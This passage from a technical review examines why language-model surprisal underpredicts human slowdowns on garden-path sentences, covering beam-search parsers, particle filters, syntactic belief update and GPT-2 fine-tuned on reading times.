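The bias helped only when the model was trained with it, and it helped most when its slope varied across attention heads. This variation may have helped because different heads could track different relations. In the best model, heads with fast decay gave more weight to the links between verbs and their subjects or objects, which are usually close together, while heads with slower decay were relatively more useful for linking a pronoun to an earlier noun.

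*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to that improvement of about 19%. Christian Clark, who led the ALiBi study, is a co-author. The paper compared several kinds of memory limit in models with two or four layers and three sets of training text, and no limit improved significantly on the standard transformer in any setting. ALiBi did slightly better than the standard transformer in two of the six settings and worse in the other four, including a two-layer model trained on two billion tokens, which is close to the earlier set-up. The statistical test allowed for differences between readers and between texts, which makes it harder for a gain to count as significant.

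The best results came from limits that depend on which words come between the current word and an earlier one, as well as how many. One of these, a learned "forgetting gate", ranked above ALiBi in every setting. This is consistent with theories in which similar words interfere with one another in memory, but the differences weren't significant. Restricting attention to the last few tokens at each layer made the fit significantly worse in every setting, which counts somewhat against the idea that word-pair statistics are what matters.

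Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that transformers with fading memory learned language better, including its syntax. However, surprisal from these models predicted reading times less well.

All three studies measured fit to ordinary text and did not test garden paths. In MV/RR garden-path sentences, people slowed down nearly 40 times as much as GPT-2's surprisal predicted. To be misled by a garden path, a model would have to lose the correct parse, which it can do while retaining every word.

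### Limiting the number of parses

Jurafsky suggested in 1996 that garden paths happen because people can hold only a limited number of parses at once. A reader with room for one or two would keep the main-verb parse of "The girl fed the lamb" and drop the reduced relative, which would make *remained* almost impossible as the next word. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea directly.

GPT-2 has no explicit parses to count, so they used RNNGs, which build each parse one action at a time. Each action opens a phrase, closes a phrase or adds the next word. To build the main-verb parse of "The girl fed", for example, the network opens a sentence and a noun phrase, adds *The* and *girl*, closes the noun phrase, opens a verb phrase and adds *fed*. In the reduced-relative parse, the noun phrase stays open and *fed* begins a clause inside it. The network assigns a probability to each action,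 and therefore to each parse.

Each parse gives its own prediction of the next word. The overall probability is the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each parse is:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | parse) × P(parse | words so far)

A short sentence can have too many partial parses to add up, so the researchers used beam search. After each word, the program keeps only the most probable parses, up to a fixed number called the beam width. With a width of 1 it keeps a single parse, as in Frazier and Rayner's theory, and with a very large width it comes close to Levy's ideal reader, who keeps them all.

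Timkey, Dillon and Linzen trained 20 RNNGs, ten on 42 million words of the BLLIP corpus and ten on BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection that includes speech to children, subtitles and stories. In each group, five models worked top-down, opening a phrase before they reached its first word, and five used a "left-corner" strategy, opening it just after. The models parsed well. The left-corner BabyLM models scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard test, compared with 0.95 for the program that had labelled their training text. The researchers ran every model at 12 beam widths from 1 to 1,000 and compared the predictions with the SAP self-paced reading times, again using fillers to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows reading.

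The garden-path effect was largest at beam widths between 2 and 10. It shrank and levelled off at wider settings, and was smallest at a width of 1. Models keeping only one parse often parsed the control sentence badly too, so *remained* was about equally surprising in both sentences.

Beam width is only a rough measure of how many interpretations a model has available. Two parses can agree that *fed* is the main verb and differ only in whether a prepositional phrase will follow *the lamb*. Even among 1,000 parses, it was quite common for none to contain the correct interpretation. The researchers therefore added two conditions in which they controlled the interpretations themselves:

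- **Forced garden path.** They took the 1,000 parses of the ambiguous sentence, removed every parse with the correct interpretation, and calculated surprisal from the rest.
- **Fully parallel.** They made sure that the correct interpretation was available. To do this they replaced the ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one (*given* for *sent*, for example), parsed the new sentence, put the original verb back into those parses, and added them to the set.

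As expected, the forced condition produced larger effects than the fully parallel one. But after conversion to milliseconds, the effects in both conditions were far smaller than the human slowdown in all three constructions. The same was true at every beam width, with either parsing strategy and either set of training text.

### Why the wrong parse is not surprising enough

The forced condition matters most because it fully meets the hypothesis's requirements. The model has no access to the correct interpretation, and *remained* is ungrammatical under all the remaining ones, but the word's surprisal is still too low to match human difficulty.

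The earlier two-parse example shows how this can happen. It gave *remained* a probability of 0.0001 under the main-verb parse and 0.1 under the reduced relative. If only the main-verb parse is left, the surprisal of *remained* is

−log₂(0.0001) = 13.3 bits

The control stays at 3.3 bits, so the difference in surprisal grows from 4.3 bits to 10. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is about 20 milliseconds, while people slowed by more than 300. Removing the correct parse more than doubles the predicted slowdown, but it is still less than a tenth of the human one.

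For the gap to reach the necessary 150 bits, the main-verb parse would have to give *remained* a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. In *LM surprisal underpredicts garden path effects even with limited syntactic parallelism*, an earlier conference version of the study, Timkey and Linzen (2025) attribute the failure to the RNNGs not giving ungrammatical continuations low enough probabilities. Training discourages such low probabilities because it penalises a model severely when a word it rated nearly impossible appears, and real text contains typos and unfinished sentences. The models also learned from parses produced by an automatic parser, some of which were probably wrong.

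The results on ordinary filler sentences raise another difficulty for the hypothesis. Surprisal predicted reading times on these sentences better as the beam widened, with most of the improvement coming by a width of about 25. If people can hold only a fixed number of parses, the same width should suit both kinds of sentence, but garden paths favour widths of 2 to 10. One possible explanation is that 25 of an RNNG's parses may amount to only one or two interpretations. Another is that narrow beams fit the fillers badly because they produce bad parses, which human readers may avoid in some other way. Either explanation would make the mismatch less damaging, but neither addresses the size of the effect.

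### Losing parses by chance

Beam search always keeps the most probable parses, but people might lose parses less predictably. In a particle filter, a fixed number of "particles" each hold one parse. When a new word arrives, the program gives more weight to particles whose parses made that word likely. It then draws a new set at random from the old one, favoring particles with more weight and sometimes drawing the same one more than once. A parse with low probability may be lost because none of its particles are drawn.

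Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, prove that limiting readers to a few randomly drawn parses raises average surprisal, and show that the increase is largest for words that support an unlikely parse. Random draws leave a word's average probability unchanged, but because surprisal is logarithmic, it rises more for readers who lose the correct parse than it falls for those whose draws favor it. They offer this as a possible explanation of the garden-path shortfall within surprisal theory.

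Suppose a reader has ten particles and the reduced relative has a probability of 0.05. The chance that no particle holds the reduced relative is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the surprisal of *remained* is then 13.3 bits. In most of the remaining cases, one particle holds it, and the surprisal is 6.6 bits. The average is about 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for a reader who keeps every parse. Sampling parses at random would also make the difficulty vary from one reading to the next, as it seems to in people.

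Each new draw can eliminate more parses, so a longer ambiguous stretch should make a garden-path sentence harder to process even if the extra words carry no information. Psycholinguists call this a digging-in effect. Earlier work with a particle filter attributed the effect to readers failing to parse the sentence at all, but Maina-Kilaas and Levy show that a longer ambiguous stretch should also slow readers who succeed. They expect beam search to produce digging-in at least as strongly, because it removes unlikely parses by design. If careful experiments found no such slowing, that would count against the idea that readers redraw their parses at regular intervals.

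Timkey, Dillon and Linzen doubt that particle filters would change their result. A search method decides which parses are available, but it has no influence on how surprising a word is under a given parse. Maina-Kilaas and Levy's own mathematics supports them on this. After enough draws, each reader is left with a single parse, and average surprisal can rise no further. In the example, 95% of readers end up with the main-verb parse and 5% with the reduced relative, so the limit is

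0.95 × 13.3 + 0.05 × 3.3 = 12.8 bits

The table compares the cases, with the control at 3.3 bits throughout and a cost of 2 milliseconds per bit.

| Parses available | Average surprisal of *remained* | Gap from control | Predicted slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parses | 7.6 bits | 4.3 bits | 9 ms |
| Ten particles, one draw | 10.5 bits | 7.2 bits | 14 ms |
| One parse per reader, after many draws | 12.8 bits | 9.5 bits | 19 ms |
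| Wrong parse only | 13.3 bits | 10.0 bits | 20 ms |

One way past this limit is for a parse to give the word a probability of exactly zero, as a strict grammar would. The average surprisal is then infinite if some readers have lost every other parse. But infinite surprisal predicts that those readers never get past the word, when they actually pause and carry on. To get a large but finite effect from surprisal alone, the model's word probabilities have to change. Yoshida and colleagues tried this by training models further on human reading times.

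## Does tracking changes in sentence structure work better than surprise at words?

Another approach uses a model's probabilities to calculate something other than surprisal. A word can have high surprisal because its grammatical role is unexpected, as with *remained* after "The girl fed the lamb", or because it is a rare word in an ordinary role. Surprisal theory predicts that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading difficulty, whichever source it comes from.

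The shortfall could arise because readers slow down mostly when they have to revise the structure of a sentence. Filler sentences contain plenty of uncommon words but few structural surprises, so the rate of about 2 milliseconds per bit estimated from them would mainly reflect vocabulary. A bit of structural surprise could slow readers far more. The MV/RR effect requires 75 milliseconds per bit, which is absurd for surprisal as a whole but could be reasonable for structural change alone. Most words in ordinary prose hardly change the reader's view of the structure, so even at that rate they would barely slow reading.

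### Surprise at a word's grammatical role

Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen tried to isolate structural surprise in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*. They used supertags from a theory called Combinatory Categorial Grammar. A supertag is a detailed part-of-speech label that specifies what a word combines with. In "The squirrels gathered near the tree", *gathered* has the supertag S\NP because it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. In "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", its supertag is (S\NP)/NP because it also needs a noun phrase on its right. The supertags of a whole sentence often allow only one parse.

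The researchers trained four LSTMs to do two things at once: predict the next word, and identify the supertag of the word just read. To find how likely a supertag is before the next word appears, they added up its probability over every word that could come next:

P_before(tag) = Σ P(word) × P(tag | word)

Even after the word appears, its supertag may be uncertain, as with *gathered* until the reader sees what follows. The measure therefore weights each supertag by its probability once the word is known:

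syntactic surprisal = −log₂ Σ P_after(tag) × P_before(tag)

In "the newfound microbes", a model might give the word *microbes* a probability of 1 in 100,000 but the supertag for a noun a probability of 0.9. Ordinary surprisal would then be 16.6 bits, and syntactic surprisal only about 0.15 bits. In "girls trying to save up", by contrast, *trying* begins a reduced relative clause and scores high on both measures. Across the filler sentences, syntactic surprisal did not reliably correlate with word frequency, so the measure seems to leave out vocabulary.

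Arehalli and colleagues then fitted regressions to the SAP fillers and used them to predict the garden-path effects. The table shows how much the predicted effect changed, in milliseconds, when they added syntactic surprisal to a regression with ordinary surprisal. It combines differences that the paper gives separately.

| Construction | Disambiguating word | First spillover word | Second spillover word | Total |
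|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | +3.7 | +1.1 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| NP/S | +2.4 | +1.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| NP/Z | +2.3 | +0.8 | −2.5 | +0.6 |

Most of the gain at the first two words disappears at the third, so syntactic surprisal mainly makes the predicted slowdown start earlier rather than making it larger. Over the same three words, readers of MV/RR sentences slowed by more than 300 milliseconds. The paper suggests that people may give structure more weight than language models do because people have to understand the sentence, while a model only has to predict its words. Weighting structure separately isn't enough, at least when the weight comes from filler sentences and the structure is represented by supertags.

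Supertags may be the wrong thing to track. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, point out that the measure considers only the supertag of the newest word. When *remained* appears, the reader also has to change the analysis of *fed* from a main verb to part of a relative clause, and syntactic surprisal does not include that revision. (This is the Hale who first proposed surprisal theory.)

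They also object to the formula. Suppose two supertags are equally likely before a word appears and still equally likely afterwards. The reader has learned nothing about the word's role, but the formula gives

−log₂ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1 bit

A measure of revision should be zero when nothing has changed.

### Splitting surprisal into two parts

Levy's proof that surprisal equals the size of a reader's update depends on including the words in each structure. A structure then either contains the new word or clashes with it. Suppose instead that T is only the tree, without the words. A tree makes some words more likely than others but rarely determines which one comes next, so Bayes' rule gives

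P_new(T) / P_old(T) = P(word | T) / P(word)

where all the probabilities also depend on the words so far. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trees, with their new probabilities as weights, gives

surprisal = belief update + remaining surprise

The belief update is the relative entropy between the new and old beliefs about trees. The remaining surprise is the average of −log₂ P(word | T), or roughly how surprising the word would still be to someone who already knew the structure. Hoover (2024) derives this split in *The Cost of Information* and calls the second part "reconstruction information", because you would need it, along with the structure, to work out the exact word.

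In the example from the start, surprisal at *remained* is 7.6 bits. Of these, 4.1 bits are the belief update, as the probability of the reduced relative rises from 5% to 98%, and the other 3.5 bits are remaining surprise. In the control, "who was" has already settled the structure, so the belief update is zero and all 3.3 bits are remaining surprise.

Hoover illustrates the difference with a ten-sided die, adapting a 1959 example by the psychologist Fred Attneave. You guess that the die will land on 5, and it lands on 8. The surprisal of an 8 is log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. But if you only care whether your guess was right, the roll raises your confidence that it was wrong from 90% to 100%, a change of 0.15 bits. The other 3.2 bits come from learning which wrong number came up.

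Misspelled words test the same idea in reading. A misspelling is a very improbable string of letters, but if readers recognise the intended word, it hardly changes what they think the sentence means. In *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that self-paced reading times for such words followed the size of the belief update, not surprisal. A small belief update might also explain why agreement errors slowed people less than MV/RR and NP/Z sentences did.

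Surprisal predicts too much difficulty for misspellings but too little for garden paths. It splits into belief update and a remainder, neither of which can be negative, so belief update can never exceed surprisal when both come from the same probabilities. Replacing surprisal with belief update can therefore help with garden paths only if a bit of structural information adds more reading time than other bits, or if belief update separates garden-path sentences from their controls more accurately.

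### Measuring the change over whole trees

Zhou and colleagues define a syntactic belief update as the difference between two probability distributions over parse trees, one from before a word appears and one from after. They measure it with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ P_new(T) × [P_new(T) / P_old(T)]^(α − 1)

All these measures are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The researcher chooses the number α to control which changes count most. A high α gives more weight to trees whose probability has grown by a large factor, especially if they are now likely, while a low α gives more weight to changes among unlikely trees. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes relative entropy.

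For the two-parse example with α = 2, the update at *remained* is

log₂ (0.98² / 0.05 + 0.02² / 0.95) = 4.3 bits

The table compares this with other values of α and with surprisal.

| Measure | Ambiguous sentence | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief update, α = 0.5 | 3.0 bits | 0 | 3.0 bits |
| Belief update, α = 1 | 4.1 bits | 0 | 4.1 bits |
| Belief update, α = 2 | 4.3 bits | 0 | 4.3 bits |
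| Surprisal | 7.6 bits | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

The gap is nearly the same for surprisal and the two larger values of α. Raising α further would not help here, because the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest factor by which any tree's probability grows. That factor is just under 20, for the reduced relative. Belief update has an advantage in this example because its value for the control drops to zero. A regression can then assign a long delay to each bit without also predicting a long delay at *remained* in the control. To produce a 300-millisecond slowdown from 4.1 bits, each bit would have to add about 73 milliseconds.

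### A parser for half-read sentences

Calculating the divergence requires probabilities for the same set of trees before and after each word. This is awkward when the sentence isn't finished, because its trees would normally grow as words arrive. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reader knows how many words are coming. In self-paced reading this is at least possible, since the row of dashes shows the length of the sentence from the beginning. Their parser works on the whole sentence from the first word, with a mask in place of each word still to come. For "The old man the boat", in which *man* is the verb, it compares its beliefs about

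- "The old man" followed by three masks, and
- "The old man the" followed by two masks.

The third mask in the first version stands for the full stop. Before the second *the*, the parser should strongly favour *man* as a noun. Afterwards, it should shift towards *man* as a verb, and the size of that shift is the predicted difficulty at the second *the*.

The trees are dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In the main-verb parse of "The girl fed the lamb", *fed* is at the top of the tree and *girl* depends on it. In the reduced-relative parse, *fed* depends on *girl*, and a later verb is at the top. So a new word can change the links between earlier words. Supertags for only the newest word cannot capture this change.

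To get a probability for each tree, the parser gives every possible link a score and multiplies the scores of the links in the tree:

P(tree) = product of its link scores / sum of such products over all trees

A ten-word sentence has a billion possible trees, counting those with a single top word, so adding them up one at a time would be slow. The Matrix-Tree Theorem from graph theory gives the sum directly, as the determinant of a matrix made from the link scores. Zhou and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence needs only three of these sums. With Z for a sum over all trees,

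D_α = log Z_old + (log Z_mixed − α × log Z_new) / (α − 1)

where Z_mixed uses link scores equal to (new score)^α × (old score)^(1 − α).

The link scores come from RoBERTa, a transformer originally trained to fill in masked words. The researchers trained it further on English sentences with their dependency trees marked. In 90% of cases they masked everything after a random point, so that the parser learned to guess the structure of unfinished sentences. It attached 94% of words correctly when given whole sentences, and 78% when the test also included unfinished ones. Some of those errors are unavoidable, since the start of a sentence often doesn't determine the rest. But the parser also has the exact number of remaining words, which listeners never get and readers may not use, even when they can see the dashes.

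### What the measure gets right

Zhou and colleagues compared belief update with ordinary surprisal and syntactic surprisal on the 72 garden-path sentences in the SAP benchmark and their controls. For each sentence, they used these measures to predict the total reading time for the disambiguating word and the two words after it. All three measures came from versions of RoBERTa with similar further training, so differences in the underlying network are unlikely to explain the results. Surprisal from GPT-2 gave similar results to surprisal from RoBERTa.

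They first fitted the regressions directly to the garden-path sentences and their controls. Only belief update reproduced the human order of difficulty, with NP/S easiest, then NP/Z, then MV/RR. Ordinary surprisal predicted about as much difficulty for MV/RR as for NP/S. Syntactic surprisal correctly predicted that NP/S would be easiest but did not distinguish NP/Z from MV/RR. Belief update also correlated most strongly with the slowdowns across all 72 sentences, followed by syntactic surprisal, then ordinary surprisal.

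This is progress, because changing how much difficulty each bit of surprisal adds cannot correct the order that surprisal predicts. But getting the order of three constructions right is not much evidence, because a measure unrelated to difficulty would have a one in six chance of doing so.

Within each construction, belief update predicted which sentences were harder no better than the other measures did, and syntactic surprisal generally did best, though these estimates were noisy. Belief update's higher overall correlation therefore comes mainly from the same differences between constructions, and adds less evidence than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues explain that sentences of one type have nearly identical structures before and after the disambiguating word, so the parser's beliefs change by similar amounts. Readers' slowdowns on these sentences vary much more.

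Other structural measures also distinguish the easier garden paths from the harder ones. *Sheaves and garden-path sentences* (Wang and Sadrzadeh, 2023) predicted slowdowns of 63 milliseconds for NP/S and 110 for NP/Z, compared with surprisal's predictions of 24 and 30 and observed slowdowns of 87 and 400. The structural predictions were therefore fairly close for NP/S but still far too low for NP/Z. *How can large language models become more human?* (Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Incompatibility Fraction, which combines a language model's word predictions with trees from a dependency parser. It outperformed surprisal on two sets of garden-path sentences. *Extracting structure from an LLM* (Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues, 2025) again found that a structural measure correlated better with reading times than surprisal did. These results make it less likely that belief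 update produced the right order by chance, although the three papers come from overlapping teams, and Stanojević worked on the last two as well as on belief update.

### The size of the slowdown

Belief update still predicts too small a slowdown in all three constructions, even when the regression fits the slowdown per bit to the garden-path data. Higher values of α bring the predictions closer. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that readers are most sensitive to changes in their most likely parses, perhaps because they don't keep the unlikely ones. Timkey and colleagues had forced their grammar-based models to drop the correct parse and still found far too little surprisal, but they measured surprise at the word, not the change in structure.

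Fitting to the garden-path sentences is also a much easier test than the one surprisal failed in earlier studies, which estimated the slowdown per bit from filler sentences. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the slowdown from three-word stretches of the fillers, the predicted effects shrank and the overall correlation fell. Belief update still predicted larger effects than the other two measures and ordered the constructions correctly, but it accounted for far less than the full slowdown.

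The drop weakens the explanation that revising structure is very difficult for readers but vocabulary hides this difficulty. If every structural revision, large or small, caused the same high level of difficulty, a good measure of revision should detect it in ordinary sentences too. The explanation could still hold if the parser often registers changes in structure that readers don't experience, because the regression would then underestimate the difficulty of a real change.

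Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this in a preliminary test. They adjusted the parser after the disambiguating verb so that it gave the correct links among the words seen so far a probability near 1, in both the garden paths and the controls. Belief update then no longer underpredicted the slowdown for NP/S and MV/RR. However, this version was also fitted to the garden-path data, and the researchers supplied the correct links at the word where readers have to work them out. Paape and colleagues' processing tree had a similar advantage because the researchers specified which sentences were ambiguous.

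Alternatively, difficulty may not increase by the same amount with every bit. Hoover gives a reason to expect it to rise steeply. If a reader revises their beliefs by drawing possible interpretations at random from the old beliefs and reweighting them to fit the new word, the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the size of the belief update, roughly as 2 to the power of the update in bits. An update of one bit needs about 2 draws, and one of 4.1 bits needs about 17. Small revisions in ordinary text would then cause very little difficulty, and a straight line fitted to them would badly underpredict the difficulty of a garden path.

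The eye-tracking test in which Timkey and colleagues matched garden-path words with equally surprising fillers would not rule out a curve of this kind either. Two words with the same surprisal can produce very different belief updates, so a curve based on belief update could predict different reading times for them. Zhou and colleagues mention a steeper relation as a possible explanation for the drop but did not test one.

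### Which structure, and which measure?

Surprisal is convenient because researchers don't have to say what structures readers build. Zhou and colleagues think this is why surprisal fails on garden paths, and *Surprisal is Not a Theory* argues more generally that assumptions about structure remain hidden in whichever model supplies the probabilities. Belief update makes those assumptions explicit, but its results then depend on them.

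The published results use Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies. In the phrase "in Paris", this scheme makes *Paris* depend on *in*, while standard Universal Dependencies makes *in* depend on *Paris*. In preliminary tests, standard trees often failed to produce the human pattern. This is worrying because the two schemes mostly describe the same analyses in different ways, and renaming the possible structures does not change the divergence between two sets of beliefs. Much of the difference probably comes from how well the parser learns each scheme, which reveals little about readers.

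The formula also matters. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the divergence between trees with cross-entropy, which also includes the uncertainty left after the word, the predictions got worse. They conclude that reading difficulty depends on how much readers' beliefs change, not on how uncertain readers remain. But for supertags, replacing cross-entropy with a divergence made little difference, so the better formula does not help much without the trees. The researchers tried several combinations of grammar and formula on the same three English constructions, so the successful one still needs to be tested on garden paths that were not used to choose it.

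Belief update is closer to Levy's theory than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they present it as a way to quantify reanalysis. Cotterell (2026) notes in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that, on Levy's interpretation, surprisal is already supposed to include the difficulty of reanalysis. Belief update keeps Levy's proposal that difficulty is the size of a change in belief, but limits those beliefs to sentence structure, leaving out the words. Like Levy's theory, it is a single-stage account.

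One clear disagreement with repair theories remains. The divergence depends on how much probability moves between trees, not on how different the trees are. If a reader's belief in the correct parse rises from 5% to 98%, the predicted slowdown is the same whether the new parse changes one link or six, and whether the mistake is easy or hard to find. Frazier and Rayner's selective reanalysis predicts that both affect reading time. Comparing sentences that have the same change in belief but differ in how hard they are to repair would show which account is right.

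## Can a model be trained to show the full effect, and would that rescue surprisal theory?

Belief update calculates a new measure from a language model's existing probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues instead kept surprisal and changed the probabilities by training GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences.

When surprisal predicts too small a slowdown, either surprisal theory is wrong or the model's probabilities differ from people's. Testing more ready-made models can't rule out the second explanation, because someone could always build another model. Van Schijndel and Linzen admitted this in 2021, but they still took the repeated failures as evidence against the theory. Yoshida and colleagues set out to build a model that predicts the full slowdown.

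### Training a model on reading times

Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, where they applied it to ordinary text. Instead of learning to predict the next word, GPT-2 now learns to make its surprisal a better predictor of reading times. Each training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of garden-path sentences and their controls, and compute the surprisal of every word.
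2. Fit a regression that predicts reading times from the surprisal of each word and the two before it, along with word length, frequency and position. Leave out the disambiguating word and the two spillover words, so that the cost of a bit comes from the easy parts of the sentences.
3. Use that regression to predict the reading times of all the words, including the three left out.
4. Adjust GPT-2's parameters to reduce the loss:

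loss = average of (actual time − predicted time)² + 100 × (current rates − starting rates)²

The "rates" are the weights in the regression, including the number of milliseconds each bit adds. The second part of the loss keeps them close to their values before training. Without it, training can increase the predicted slowdown at *remained* without making the word less probable. Suppose the surprisal of ordinary words ranges from 2 to 12 bits and each bit adds 2 milliseconds, so surprisal accounts for a spread of 20 milliseconds. If training narrows that range to between 2 and 4 bits, the regression needs 10 milliseconds per bit to account for the same spread. A gap of 4 bits at *remained* then predicts a slowdown of 40 milliseconds instead of 8. In preliminary runs without the second part, training did inflate the predicted slowdown this way.

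One of the 24 sets of garden-path sentences in the SAP benchmark contained errors, so Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested the model 23 times, each time holding out one pair of sentences from each construction. They also removed any training pair that shared an ambiguous verb with the held-out pairs, or shared a word in the disambiguating or spillover positions. That left an average of about 1,645 words of training data. To test the trained model, they re-estimated the rates from the filler sentences, as earlier studies had done, and predicted the slowdown in the held-out pairs.

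### How much of the slowdown the trained models predict

The smallest GPT-2 did best. The table gives its predicted slowdown on the first spillover word as a share of the human one.

| Construction | Before training | Trained on all three constructions | Trained on this construction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% | 54% |

Training on all three constructions also corrected the predicted order of difficulty. The untrained model predicted the largest slowdown for NP/Z, while the trained model predicted the largest for MV/RR, followed by NP/Z and then NP/S, which matches the order in people.

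The test verbs were new, so GPT-2 can't have memorised them. But the comparison uses the average slowdown for each construction, and readers slow by about 200 milliseconds on most MV/RR sentences. A model could do well by adding a fixed amount of surprisal whenever it recognises the construction, even if it couldn't predict which sentences are harder than others.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether training on one construction helps with another. After training on MV/RR alone, the model's predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18.1 to 48.9 for NP/Z. They take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths, which seems partly right. The percentages in the table imply that people in their data slowed by about 50 milliseconds for NP/S and 120 for NP/Z, so the model predicted nearly all of the first slowdown and less than half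 of the second. Training raised both predictions to about the same level, although people find NP/Z much harder. The model might simply have learned to raise surprisal at a verb when no "who was", "that" or comma has come before, since every control sentence has one of these and no ambiguous sentence does.

Training made the model worse at ordinary prediction. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token, or roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. On a collection of short stories, it rose from 53 to 80, or from 5.7 bits per token to 6.3. That rise is about twice the difference between the smallest GPT-2 and the large version that Yoshida and colleagues also tested (53 against 39). They regard the model's general abilities as largely intact because random guessing would give a perplexity of over 50,000, but that is a very weak standard.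 The model's grammar declined less, with its score on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair falling only from 82% to 80%.

The trained model predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before, despite its higher perplexity, across all three model sizes and all three collections of text. This is the most impressive result in the paper, because a model that had only learned something specific to garden paths should not have improved on ordinary text. However, the loss also covers the ordinary words in the training sentences, so some of the improvement may have come from those.

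### A pattern the training could not reproduce

This method's success with garden paths would mean little if it could make GPT-2 match any pattern of reading times. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tried it on object relatives such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", where people slow down at the verb even though surprisal theory predicts that the verb will be easy to read.

Before training, the models predicted faster reading at the verb. Afterward, they predicted slower reading, but even the best model, GPT-2 large, captured only 22% of the human effect. Training on relative clauses also made most of the models worse at predicting reading times for ordinary text.

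This is some evidence that the method has limits, but the test was harder by design. Yoshida and colleagues removed the surprisal of earlier words from the regression, so that GPT-2 could not explain the slowdown as spillover from *the senator*. The regression for the garden-path models had included it. In eye tracking, the extra difficulty appears mainly at *the* and the noun, so the slowdown at the verb may be spillover, in which case there was no separate effect at the verb for the models to learn. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more training data would remove the limit.

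### Are these still predictions?

After training, GPT-2's probabilities fit the reading times better, but do they describe anything that readers expect?

The predicted effect for MV/RR grew about tenfold. If the added reading time per bit stayed the same, the gap in surprisal must have grown from about 4 bits to about 40, which makes *remained* about a trillion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in its control. No reader could have learned such odds from how often people use reduced relatives. The gap may be smaller, though, because the final test re-estimated the reading time per bit, which could have risen.

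Suppose readers repair a wrong parse, and the repair takes 300 milliseconds. A model trained to reproduce that delay at 2 milliseconds per bit would have to add 150 bits of surprisal. It would fit the data perfectly, but its surprisal would just be the repair time in different units. Kiegeland and colleagues had already asked what such a model explains, if anything.

The obvious way to check is to ask people what they expect. In a cloze task, people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a particular word serves as its probability. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that this can't measure very small probabilities. If a model lowers the probability of *remained* from 1 in 200 to 1 in a trillion, the other words gain only half a percentage point between them. A few hundred completions would be too few to distinguish the two models.

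Eye movements offer a better test, which Yoshida and colleagues did not run. In Timkey and colleagues' data, surprisal came close to the slowdown when readers moved forward but fell far short when they reread. Raising the surprisal of the disambiguating word should raise both predictions. GPT-2 predicted a forward slowdown of 12 milliseconds on the disambiguating word, and the largest prediction from any model for go-past time on the next word was 29. If training multiplied both by five, roughly what it did for NP/Z, the results would be

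forward reading: 12 × 5 = 60 ms, against a human range of 6 to 27 ms

go-past time: 29 × 5 = 145 ms, against a human range of 441 to 712 ms

The first is now much too large and the second is still much too small. Multiplying by ten gives 120 and 290, which makes the first error worse without fixing the second. This calculation is rough because it assumes that each bit of surprisal has the same effect on each measure after training as before. But it shows why self-paced reading is easier to fit. Self-paced reading gives one delay per word, which a model can match by changing one probability, while eye tracking gives several measures per word, and a single surprisal has to predict them all.

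### A language model for any pattern of difficulty

Yoshida and colleagues worry about their own success. If researchers can always train a model until it fits, no reading experiment could count against surprisal theory. Cotterell proves a version of this worry mathematically. Take any measure of difficulty whatsoever, and give each possible next word a probability that falls as its difficulty rises:

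P(word | words so far) = e^(−difficulty) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−difficulty) over all possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm gives

surprisal = difficulty + log Z

so within any one context, surprisal and difficulty differ only by a constant. Apart from a mild condition which ensures that sentences eventually end, the proof needs nothing else. A language model exists for every pattern of difficulty, including patterns that no human reader shows.

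Cotterell's version of surprisal theory allows the constant log Z to differ between contexts. Garden-path experiments compare the same word in two contexts, so letting each context have its own constant would give the theory too much freedom. But a modeller could fit the reading times even without separate constants. Usually only one word follows each context in an experiment, so the modeller can give that word whatever probability fits its reading time and spread the rest over the other words in the vocabulary.

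A suitable model was therefore certain to exist. Yoshida and colleagues show that GPT-2 can learn to produce most of the effect from a small amount of data, even on verbs absent from that data, while still working as a language model. This weakens the argument from repeated failure, but it doesn't make surprisal theory more likely to be true, because a model could also have learned these slowdowns if repair caused them. Cotterell, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the training method, now calls such refitting "a symptom of the problem, rather than a solution".

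Cotterell's proof matches only one difficulty score per word, and Cotterell leaves backward eye movements as an open problem. If surprisal has to predict both forward reading and rereading, with the effect of each bit on each measure estimated from ordinary text, it cannot fit some patterns of data. Such data could refute surprisal theory, provided its defenders accept both measures as tests of it.

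### Where should the probabilities come from?

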